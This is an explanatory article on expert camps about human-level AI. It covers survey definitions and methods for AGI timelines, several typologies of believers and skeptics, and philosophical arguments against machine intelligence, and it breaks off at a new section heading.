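# Expert Camps on Human-Level AI: Antagonistic, Neutral and Enthusiastic Positions, and What Surveys Show

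## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about human-level AI?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do all or nearly all of what humans can do with their minds, at least as well as humans can. The idea is as old as the field. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Müller and Bostrom (2016) recount in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers promised general AI within a few decades, then retreated to narrower problems for a long time, while a small minority kept pursuing the original goal under the label artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is now the most common name for human-level AI, and several companies say openly that they are trying to build it.

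Expert opinion on human-level AI falls roughly into three positions. Antagonists think full human-level AI is impossible, incoherent as a goal, or too remote to guide research. Neutral experts think it may be possible but don't commit to whether it will arrive or should be pursued. Enthusiasts think it is achievable and likely within decades or sooner, though they don't necessarily expect it to turn out well. Researchers have defined these positions in different ways, and individual experts may not fit neatly into them.

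### Five questions

Two people arguing about whether "AGI is coming" may not be arguing about the same thing. At least five questions are in play:

1. Is human-level AI possible in principle? Philosophy has as much to do with this one as engineering, and no date enters into it.
2. Can present methods reach it? A person can say yes to the first question and no here, for instance because they think that neural networks trained on huge amounts of data lack something that brains have.
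3. When will it arrive? An answer is a timeline, a forecast that usually takes the form of probabilities by year.
4. Should anyone pursue it? *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) attacks the goal itself, on the grounds that human abilities are not truly general and that imitating them is too small an ambition for AI. That objection would stand even if human-level AI were a year away.
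5. Will the outcome be good?

In surveys that ask some of these questions separately, people's answers to one don't reliably predict their answers to another. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. About 68% thought a good outcome from superhuman AI was more likely than a bad one, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals, who expect roughly human-level AI by 2040 but think the consequences might be horrible.

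The 2023 survey's closest question to whether human-level AI should be pursued at all was about the speed of AI progress. About 35% of respondents would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future with slower progress over the following five years, 38% with faster progress, and 27% with no change. This is a poor substitute, since many people who want slower progress still want to reach human-level AI.

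Three invented people show how the answers can cross:

- A neuroscientist has no doubt that a machine could match the brain, because the brain is itself a physical mechanism. She thinks language models are the wrong road, puts human-level AI after 2100, and wants governments to pay for the search for a better road.
- An engineer at an AI company expects current methods to get there by 2030. He puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five and would sign a ban tomorrow.
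- A researcher in medical imaging finds 2045 plausible and expects the results to be benign. He regards the whole pursuit as a waste of money, because specialised tools would help more patients sooner.

It is hard to say which of them is "for" AGI. The engineer is the most enthusiastic about the prospect but is also the only one who wants to stop it. The neuroscientist would sound like a sceptic in an argument about chatbots but like a believer in a philosophy seminar.

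### What would count as human-level

Experts also disagree about how to define human-level AI. In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether that amounted to general intelligence.

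AGI has no standard definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires matching the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, sets four conditions in its AGI question, including general robotic abilities, as 80,000 Hours notes in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts.

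Survey designers have mostly used other terms. For a questionnaire in 2012, Müller and Bostrom avoided "human-level", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance, and also "AGI", which would have tied them to one group of researchers. They coined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning a machine that could work in most human professions and do no worse there than a typical human. (One expert wrote back, unable to say what a typical human is.)

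The researchers who ran a 2016 survey kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly, partly because they feared that earlier respondents had pictured something modest, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) introduced the new wording to the literature, under which HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues used the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so an HLMI date from 2012 and one from 2023 are forecasts of different things.

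Surveys also use other definitions of human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey that asked about machines that together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Futures Project's invitation to a public forecasting survey, *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, counts only cognitive tasks.

Full automation of labour is the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Like the definition of HLMI used since 2016, it excludes work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

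A hypothetical system could do all desk work better and more cheaply than any person but be unable to wire a house or operate on a patient.

| Definition | Does the desk-only system qualify? |
|---|---|
| AGI, ten cognitive domains | Very likely |
| HLMI, cognitive tasks only | Yes |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Only if desk work makes up most of the economic value |
| HLMI, 2012 wording | Depends on how one counts professions |
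| HLMI, 2019 wording | No, unless physical tasks are under a tenth of the list |
| HLMI, wording since 2016 | No |
| Full automation of labour | No |
| AGI, Metaculus question | No, for want of robotics |

Müller and Bostrom later regretted not saying whether "most" in their 2012 wording meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. As 80,000 Hours notes, the Metaculus conditions don't test long, self-directed work, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

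Forecasts can also differ in whether they concern the first appearance of a capable system, its wide deployment, or measurable change in society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates these three events. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The RAND study is inconsistent, however, when it describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. The survey wording is "Think feasibility, not adoption", although Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents answered about adoption instead.

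Respondents put the dates for HLMI and for full automation decades apart, even though by that wording they should nearly coincide, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. So part of the disagreement about timelines is about words. But people also disagree for other reasons. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions.

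### How opinions become a date

In the 2023 survey, each respondent's forecast consisted of only three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For HLMI, all respondents were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the forecast leaves out the possibility of a world war, for example.

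The simplest summary is the median, the middle answer once all the answers stand in order. Müller and Bostrom reported medians of the years people gave. Grace and colleagues took a longer route. They fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to arrival by year t, the aggregate for n respondents is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

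and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. For HLMI in the 2023 survey that year was 2047.

Here are five invented respondents. The fifth answers "never", so her curve lies flat at zero.

| Respondent | Year of 50% chance | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2030 | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| B | 2035 | 50% | 85% | 98% |
| C | 2045 | 20% | 60% | 93% |
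| D | 2090 | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| E | never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median | 2045 | 20% | 60% | 93% |
| Mean | none | 31% | 50% | 70% |

The median date is 2045, which is in effect C's opinion. It would be the same if D had answered 2900, or if all five had answered 2045, so it doesn't show that two people expect human-level AI within a decade and one rejects the idea outright. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2050. The full curve holds a little more information, because it can never rise above 80% while E contributes nothing, but quoting only the 2050 date omits this.

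Surveys also differ in how they treat answers of "never". Müller and Bostrom left them out of their averages. Doing the same here leaves four people and moves the median five years earlier, to 2040, only because the sceptic's answer is excluded. Their real data probably moved less at the 50% mark, where only 7 of 170 respondents ticked "never", though 28 did at the 90% mark. Someone who names a year for 50% and ticks "never" for 90% has doubts about human-level AI but does not think it impossible, so a count of "never" answers means little without the probability attached to it. Grace and colleagues included "never" answers and recorded them as 100,000,000 years.

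Averaging the years doesn't work, because a single very late answer can dominate the mean. With E at 100 million years, the mean wait for the five invented respondents is about 20 million years. Adamczewski (2024) found the same problem in real answers when he reanalysed the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among people asked how long until full automation of labour has a 50% chance, the median answer was 70 years and the mean about 784,000. Even without any "never" answers, the mean runs late because respondents can't choose a date in the past but can choose one arbitrarily far in the future. In the 2012 questionnaire, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 and the mean was 2081.

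There is no single correct way to summarize these answers. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and full-automation answers, used medians instead of means, and got a 50% date of 2073 from the same survey that produced the 2047 date. He is quite unsure that the median is the better choice, but much more confident that a summary should show the spread of opinion. The answers on full automation support this view. For 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave a probability near zero and another gave one near 100%, so the average of the two clusters matches almost nobody's answer.

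### Wording, invitations and refusals

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording or form of a question rather than its content. For instance, the fixed-year and fixed-probability forms measure the same belief, but answers to the fixed-year form consistently imply later dates.

A selection effect distorts a survey's results when the people asked, or the people who answer, differ from the experts they are supposed to represent. One of the four groups that Müller and Bostrom invited had attended conferences on AGI. Most people at such conferences already think AGI is worth pursuing, so the group's median date can't be taken as the view of experts in general.

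Non-response occurs when invited people don't answer the survey or skip some of its questions. In 2023, about 15% of the researchers invited took part. A low response rate biases the results only if people's reasons for not answering are related to the opinions being measured. To reduce this risk, the organisers kept the invitation vague and, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".

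Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and for decades the best-known critic of AI's ambitions, declined to fill in Müller and Bostrom's 2012 questionnaire. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote. To check whether people who had not responded held different views, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them for answers, and three replied. Their answers gave no sign that the majority who had not responded expected human-level AI later, but three is a very small sample, and people who respond to a personal email may differ from those who think the survey is a waste of time.

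## How have experts been sorted into camps?

The labels antagonistic, neutral and enthusiastic are plain descriptions with no clear author. Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey looks like a possible source, because they commented on the outlook of two of the four groups they invited. They describe people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI as mostly theorists, often critical of large claims for easy progress, and people from the AGI conferences as committed to the view that the field should return to general intelligence. For the other two groups, members of a Greek professional association and the most-cited authors in AI, they mention publications, seniority and technical work but no shared opinion.

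Müller and Bostrom don't call the groups in this list antagonists, enthusiasts or neutrals, and the answers don't fit those labels. The critical theorists gave a median date of 2048 for a 50% chance of HLMI, while both groups without a stated outlook gave 2050. Only 43 theorists answered, and Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at their conference, refused, so the two-year gap means very little, but the answers show no sign of a hostile bloc. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) does call the AGI group the "most enthusiastic", but in reference to completing the survey.

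The three labels also mix answers to different questions. Experts can be labeled antagonists for their views on whether human-level AI is possible, when it will arrive, or whether it is a good goal, but only the first two questions determine who is an enthusiast. The neuroscientist in the earlier example fits none of the labels. Her predicted date, after 2100, is too late for an enthusiast, she is too committed to the goal to be neutral, and she would not consider herself antagonistic.

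So the labels are useful mainly as shorthand for roughly where someone stands. Other authors have defined their camps more deliberately.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

The most detailed typology comes from *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), by two scholars of government at Georgetown University. They sort people by whether they expect AI to transform society, and deliberately set aside whether the change would be good. "Transformationalists" believe that AGI is on the horizon and will alter the human condition. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will meet those expectations. Fisher and Severini see the skeptics as a collective reaction to the transformationalists by people who arrived at their doubts separately, rather than as an organised camp.

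This line divides experts by the social effects they expect, not by when they expect human-level AI. Fisher and Severini would presumably have to call someone a skeptic if she expected human-level AI in 2035 but little change to society for generations, even though her timeline would place her with the enthusiasts.

They then divide each side into strong and weak camps according to their tolerance of epistemic risk, which is roughly the willingness to make claims that the evidence can't settle.

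| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman, Suleyman) | It is likely but not guaranteed (Bostrom) |
| Skeptics | Long-range forecasts are meaningless or a low priority, or machine intelligence is impossible (Boden, Acemoglu, Searle, McGinn) | Long-range forecasting is legitimate, but transformationalists use the wrong rate or model (Modis, Snooks) |

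The strong transformationalists begin with Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In 1983 he argued that a technological singularity, a point beyond which machine intelligence would change human life beyond recognition, was more certain than any particular technical route to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further. He derived the singularity from a law of progress that he traces back to the Big Bang, and dated it to the mid-2040s. Fisher and Severini also place two company heads in this camp, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, because both treat exponential progress as unstoppable.

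Bostrom, who ran the 2012 survey with Müller, is their example of the weak form. He said the outcome depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

Fisher and Severini suspect that the strong form still heavily influences the weak one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on expert surveys instead. But about 68% of the respondents to the 2012 survey came from conferences that the survey's organisers had run, where belief in the singularity may have been unusually common. That concern is fair, but the 68% includes the philosophy conference, where many participants were critical of such ideas. The groups from outside those conferences still gave a median of 2050, so conference selection alone doesn't explain the dates.

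Weak skeptics also accept epistemic risk, since they are willing to make forecasts that could turn out wrong. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72%, though he called the forecast notional. Fisher and Severini point out that the US figure is now about 92% and still rising.

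### What a strong skeptic rejects

Fisher and Severini's typical strong skeptic refuses to take on any epistemic risk, whereas a strong transformationalist takes on a great deal. They don't usually mean someone who is certain that human-level AI will never come. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years and expressed doubt about looking further, which doesn't imply any view about 2060. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls herself a skeptic about both the singularity and the kind of long-term thinking that goes with it.

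An expert may object to the question of when human-level AI will arrive because she thinks nobody can say anything useful about technology fifty years ahead. If so, she should doubt "never" as much as "2045". If experts are sorted as antagonistic, neutral or enthusiastic, she could be neutral, because she makes no prediction, or antagonistic, because she thinks the prospect of human-level AI shouldn't guide research. In a survey she would probably leave the date blank, which is easy to mistake for indifference. If she felt obliged to enter a very late year instead, it would look like a forecast.

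The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn are also in the strong-skeptic box, but for a different reason. Fisher and Severini read them as saying that intelligence comes only from biological evolution, and that something about that process probably rules out a non-biological version. This is a claim about every future machine, so it carries plenty of epistemic risk. The box therefore combines the view that machines can't be intelligent with the view that nobody can see that far ahead, though someone could hold either one and reject the other.

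### The three questions behind the typology

Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, if only by assumption:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could anyone recognise it? If intelligence is inherently biological, the only route to more of it is to enhance living brains. Recognition is a separate problem. Computers already beat people on many numerical measures without persuading everyone that they are intelligent.
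2. What time frame suits predictions about technology? Kurzweil works with the whole history of the universe and Acemoglu with a decade. Writers on very long-run history and mainstream social scientists share few concepts, so they have no agreed way to test each other's claims.
3. Will technological progress accelerate, hold steady or stall?

For the third question they give a simple model, which compares the growth of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that hold progress up, with the growth of innovations (I), the new ideas that remove them:

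- B > I: as technology gets more complex, each advance takes more effort than the last, and progress stagnates.
- B = I: new ideas keep pace with new obstacles, and progress stays steady.
- B < I: each innovation makes the next one cheaper, and progress runs away towards a singularity.

The model is a way of naming expectations. It doesn't provide a method for measuring B or I.

Fisher and Severini conclude that the dispute is mostly philosophical because science could not prove an answer to any of the three questions. That seems right for much of the first question but too strong for the third. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which is evidence against runaway growth but doesn't rule it out.

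They also hold that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must believe in continued exponential progress. This conflates human-level AI with the singularity. Someone could think that B = I will always hold and still expect steady progress to reach human level by 2060, if that level is close enough.

Surveys also avoid part of the first question because they define HLMI by which tasks a machine can do. A philosopher who denies that any machine could ever understand anything can therefore still predict a date for HLMI.

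### Floridi's two churches

In 2015 the philosopher Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, divided the debate into two "churches", of believers and disbelievers in what he calls true AI. He had no wish to be fair to either. His Singularitarians hold three dogmas:

- Some form of artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future.
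- It may well come to dominate humanity.
- People alive now have a primary duty to prevent it or to make sure that it is benign.

He names Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as members. AItheists believe that computers only manipulate symbols and so can never think. He cites Searle as an example.

Floridi uses "Singularitarians" for a different group of people than Fisher and Severini do, because the second dogma is about danger. Kurzweil is central to Fisher and Severini's account of the movement, but he looks forward to the singularity, so he would not meet Floridi's criteria unless he also feared it.

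Floridi places himself outside both churches. He writes that true AI is "not logically impossible but it is utterly implausible", since nobody knows how to begin building it. In a later version, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (Floridi, 2022), he equates true AI with AGI and remarks that good philosophy is usually in the boring middle. He also loosens the Singularitarians' first dogma to require only that superintelligence be "likely or at least not impossible", which, taken literally, he accepts himself.

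Floridi holds a middle position on whether true AI is logically possible, but not on whether it will arrive. He compares it to a calculation that would outlast the universe, possible on paper but "not going to happen", and criticises experts who answer only "not yet". On any practical question about timelines he agrees with the AItheists, whatever he thinks of their reasoning. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, accordingly treats Floridi and Bostrom as opposing thinkers, and under the three-way labels Floridi is an antagonist.

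### Tegmark's two axes

Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, makes the cleanest division, because he keeps two questions apart: when human-level AGI will arrive, if ever, and whether it will be good for humanity. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT. He identifies three schools that he thinks deserve to be taken seriously, and a fourth that appears only in his diagram:

- Digital utopians mostly expect human-level AGI within 20 to 100 years and are almost sure that it will be good. Google's co-founder Larry Page is his main example, along with Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton.
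- Techno-skeptics think superhuman AGI is so hard that it won't happen for hundreds of years, so worrying about it now is silly. Tegmark names Andrew Ng, then recently chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.
- Members of the beneficial-AI movement think it may well arrive this century and that the outcome depends on research done beforehand. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is their representative.
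- Luddites are convinced that the outcome will be bad, and oppose AI.

Tegmark's techno-skeptics don't have to think that human-level AI is impossible. Brooks told Tegmark he was 100% sure it wouldn't happen in his lifetime, and stood by the 100% when Tegmark asked whether he meant 99%. This forecast is very confident, but it covers only one lifetime. Brooks is much closer to being Vinge's opposite than Boden or Acemoglu is, but he is a poor fit for Fisher and Severini's strong skeptics because he was willing to forecast.

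The time axis has two weaknesses: a gap between a hundred years and "hundreds of years", and a very wide early end. In 2017 a forecast of 2110 would have put someone within the utopians' range, but today the same forecast would make them sound like a sceptic.

VICE's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Tegmark, complicates the other axis, from "good" to "bad". The people most worried about AI often also think a superintelligence with the right goals would be enormously good for the world. They expect an extreme outcome but don't know which, so a single mark on that axis would make them look lukewarm.

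Tegmark is open about his own position. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference that helped to launch the beneficial-AI movement. He treats the techno-skeptics respectfully, but defines them partly by what they fail to worry about. He and Floridi both classified the experts in a way that made the position they already held look like the sensible one.

### Sorting doubters by what is wrong with them

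The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classifies people who doubt that AI is dangerous, so his subject is the outcome more than the prospect. He belongs here because many people doubt the danger precisely because they doubt that the machines are coming. His types are:

- people with no expertise in AI safety
- AI researchers, whose expertise he considers the wrong kind
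- professional skeptics, such as the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine
- people who don't know the literature
- people who have met only weak versions of the arguments
- people with a conflict of interest or a cognitive bias

He also separates skeptics from "deniers", who reject any concern, even about systems already in use. He takes these terms from disputes about climate change. Confusingly, an "AI safety skeptic" accepts the danger but doubts that safe AI is achievable.

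Nearly every type on the list describes skeptics as unqualified or compromised, which leaves no place for someone who knows the literature well, has nothing to gain, and finds the arguments unconvincing. Yampolskiy insists that skeptics are smart and ethical people, but he also writes that a sharp mind could hardly study the best work on AI risk and stay unconvinced. If that is the starting assumption, anyone who still doubts must have something wrong with them, and the typology only classifies these faults.

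The same explanations would apply equally well to safety researchers, whose salaries depend on the belief that the risk is real. And if AI researchers are the wrong experts because they don't specialise in safety, those who qualify are mostly people who were already worried enough about the danger to build a career on it.

These explanations may still be true, since money and ignorance do affect what people believe, and a company that sells AI has an obvious interest in calling it safe. But someone has to show on other grounds that a view is mistaken before these influences can explain the mistake. Fisher and Severini collect examples of people on other sides of the debate explaining disagreement in the same way. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses pessimists about AI as naive or self-interested. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, puts the difference down to mood and attributes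 his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

In the same paper, Yampolskiy also sorts the objections themselves, which works much better. His categories include objections about priorities, such as human-level AI being too far off, and technical objections, such as superintelligence being impossible. A reader can assess those without knowing who made them. But one of the six categories is "biased objections", and it includes the claim that most AI researchers aren't worried, a factual claim that a survey could check.

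The follow-up, a longer survey with the same main title, *AI Risk Skepticism*, moves back towards diagnosing the skeptics. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". They promise to reveal the critics' motivations, at least implicitly, but later concede that they can't fairly judge whether any skeptic has a hidden motive.

### Where the schemes fail to line up

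All of these authors sorted experts by reading and argument rather than by looking for clusters in survey answers, and each did so for a different purpose. The same person can therefore fall into different camps under different schemes without changing any opinion. Floridi counts Musk as a believer because Musk fears superintelligence. Tegmark describes Musk arguing with Page, another believer, who thought this fear would only delay a good future. Fisher and Severini would group Musk and Page together despite that disagreement, since both expect AI to transform the world.

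The biggest omission is that none of the works sorts experts by whether they think present methods can reach human-level AI, though several discuss the question and Yampolskiy lists it among the objections. A researcher who thinks the field needs a completely new approach may therefore be grouped with someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible, or with someone who expects it in five years, depending on which of her other opinions the classifier considers.

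In the table, a dash means that the question plays no part in defining the camps.

| Scheme | Possible in principle? | Can present methods reach it? | When? | Should anyone pursue it? | Good outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic, neutral, enthusiastic | Some antagonists say no; the others say yes or maybe | – | Enthusiasts say within decades; some antagonists say too remote to matter | Some antagonists reject the goal; neutral experts don't commit | – |
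| Fisher and Severini | Some strong skeptics say no; others take no position | – | Transformationalists say soon; weak skeptics expect slower progress; some strong skeptics won't forecast | – | Deliberately left out |
| Floridi | AItheists say no; Singularitarians say yes | – | Singularitarians say in the foreseeable future | Singularitarians want it prevented or made safe | Singularitarians see a major danger |
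| Tegmark | – | – | Techno-skeptics say hundreds of years; utopians mostly say 20 to 100 | Luddites say no | Utopians say yes; the beneficial-AI movement says it depends; Luddites say no |
| Yampolskiy's types of skeptic | – | – | – | – | All doubt the danger; he sorts them by why they doubt it |

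## Why do some researchers reject full human-level AI?

People who think human-level AI will never arrive, or that nobody should aim for it, rely mostly on six arguments. These don't combine into one case, because some start from the premise that the mind is a kind of computer program and others from the premise that it can't be. Only some of them, if sound, would limit what machines can do.

### Skill without rules

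Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to fill in the 2012 questionnaire, wrote his first long attack on AI in 1965 as a consultant to RAND, and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs at the time consisted of explicit rules. Dreyfus argued roughly as follows:

1. Much human skill is tacit, which means that people have it without being able to put it into words.
2. A computer can do only what someone has put into explicit rules.
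3. So much of human skill is out of a computer's reach.

Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, illustrates the first premise with a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, and stays up by following a series of small curves. For a given tilt, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and knowing it wouldn't help them. Experts who try to write down what they do tend to describe a beginner's version of it, which was a serious problem for the expert systems of the 1980s.

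Alan Turing had already objected in 1950 that failing to find rules for human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. But the second premise has turned out to be the weak one. A neural network learns to recognise a cat from examples rather than from rules written by programmers, who often can't say what it has learned. Fjelland sides with Dreyfus but concedes that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, can handle tacit knowledge. Expert Go players often can say only that a position has "good shape". Dreyfus granted in 1992 that neural networks capture some of the tendencies and attitudes he considered essential to expertise.

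Fjelland therefore bases the argument instead on the premise that computers "are not in the world". People find out what causes what by changing something and watching the result. A program that only receives data can find correlations, and these can mislead it. In one demonstration, researchers trained a program to tell huskies from wolves, deliberately using pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them, and it learned to detect the snow. Google's system for tracking flu through people's searches put doctor visits in 2013 at twice the official figure, probably because it was partly detecting winter. Fjelland thinks more data can't solve the problem, because a computer has no body, no childhood and no culture.

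There are two good replies to this. First, people get most of their causal knowledge second-hand. Very few people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have run an experiment on it, and Fjelland himself explains that the researchers who established the link had to work from correlations because a proper trial would have taken decades. A system that learns from what people have written can pick up causal knowledge in the same way. Second, some programs do intervene. A software agent that changes one line of code, reruns the program and checks whether the bug is gone is doing a small experiment.

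The remaining objection to learning systems is that they lack experience. People know things from having a body that are rarely written down, so a system that learns only from text may never learn them. This is plausible for physical work, but it sets a condition for human-level AI and doesn't rule it out. Fjelland writes that computers will never acquire human-like intelligence "as long as" they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. A robot might do all three, so to conclude that human-level AI is "impossible in principle", he needs the further premise that no machine ever could.

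### Symbols and understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the characters that the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the man understands none of the conversation. A computer also only manipulates symbols by their shape, Searle argued, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

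The best-known reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. His critics think the man's own impressions prove little, because a rulebook good enough for the job would be far beyond what a person could memorise or work through. Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle's argument succeeds.

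Searle's Chinese room argument does not count against human-level AI as the surveys define it. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a person's and denies only that a mind produces them, while the survey definitions of HLMI concern only performance.

In his 1980 paper, Searle allowed that a manufactured machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that a program could supply those powers by itself. Fisher and Severini count him among those who think intelligence probably has to be biological, but he was rejecting a theory of the mind, and it's a stretch to call him an opponent of human-level AI.

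### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem in logic shows that minds can do something no computer can. The mathematician Roger Penrose argued the same in books published in 1989 and 1994.

Take a formal system F, which is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply mechanically, and suppose that it is strong enough for basic arithmetic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, and G is true. The argument against machines then runs:

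1. Suppose that everything a mathematician can prove comes from some program, and therefore from some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, it can't prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So she can do something that F can't, and the supposition was false.

The standard reply is to deny the third premise. Gödel proved only a conditional, "if F is consistent, then G", and F can prove that conditional too. To conclude G, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. But F is supposed to be a complete description of her own mathematical reasoning, and she has no way to check anything so large for hidden contradictions. She could assume that F is consistent, but a machine could add the same assumption to its axioms. That would make it a new system with a new unprovable sentence, and she would presumably be in the same position.

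The mathematician may also be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes, and Gödel's limit applies only to systems that never contradict themselves. Turing argued in the 1940s that the theorems rule out a machine that is always right, but that nobody expects an intelligent person to be always right either. Fjelland writes that Penrose "showed" that human thinking is basically not algorithmic, a much stronger claim than most logicians would accept.

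Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that people can recognise the truth of certain very unusual sentences, and no occupation depends on that. Penrose thinks this ability is a sign of a much wider kind of understanding, which he traces to undiscovered physics in the brain. If he were right, ordinary computers would lack that understanding, but a machine that used the same physics might have it.

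### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping claim of all. In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, still hold that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out the steps of the first edition's argument, which come down to these:

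1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. No mathematical model can do that for a complex system.
5. So human-level AI is impossible.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. The philosopher Simon (2023), in a review of the first edition, lists seven features of complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith give. For example, the parts of a complex system and its boundary change over time, a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling down, and tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. Weather and stock markets are typical examples of complex systems.

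Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show only that existing methods fail. They write that complex systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model", but they don't prove that nobody will find another type. They also come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. That would make the fourth premise true by definition, and the argument would then depend on whether the brain is complex in that sense. The complex-systems specialists they cite disagree with them and describe such systems as algorithmic.

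The second premise has a more serious problem. Simon distinguishes between copying a particular thing and making another thing of the same kind. Nobody can predict to the minute when a given hurricane will reach the coast, but meteorologists can build simulated hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Someone who hoped to live on as software might need a perfect copy of one brain, but human-level AI needs only something with the same kind of abilities. Simon adds that nobody has yet shown this to be possible either.

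Rapaport similarly objects to Landgrebe and Smith's view that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that comes from mathematical proof. He argues that human drivers have never had it, and that what matters is the total number of serious accidents, which doesn't have to be zero.

Landgrebe and Smith also have a second argument for their conclusion, which doesn't depend on emulating brains. People cope with an environment full of complex systems, so a machine would have to do the same, which would require models that can't exist. Simon doubts that people cope in any sense that helps the argument. If coping with a hurricane means following the forecast and getting out of the way, then rough approximations are enough, and computers produce the best ones. If coping means more than that, people can't do it.

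None of this rules out a weaker position, that human intelligence may depend on the brain's complexity in some way nobody understands yet, so that a simple machine could never have it. Simon thinks this idea deserves consideration. But he sees no clear reason why digital systems couldn't be complex too, and he thinks neural networks already show several of the seven features while they are learning.

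### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

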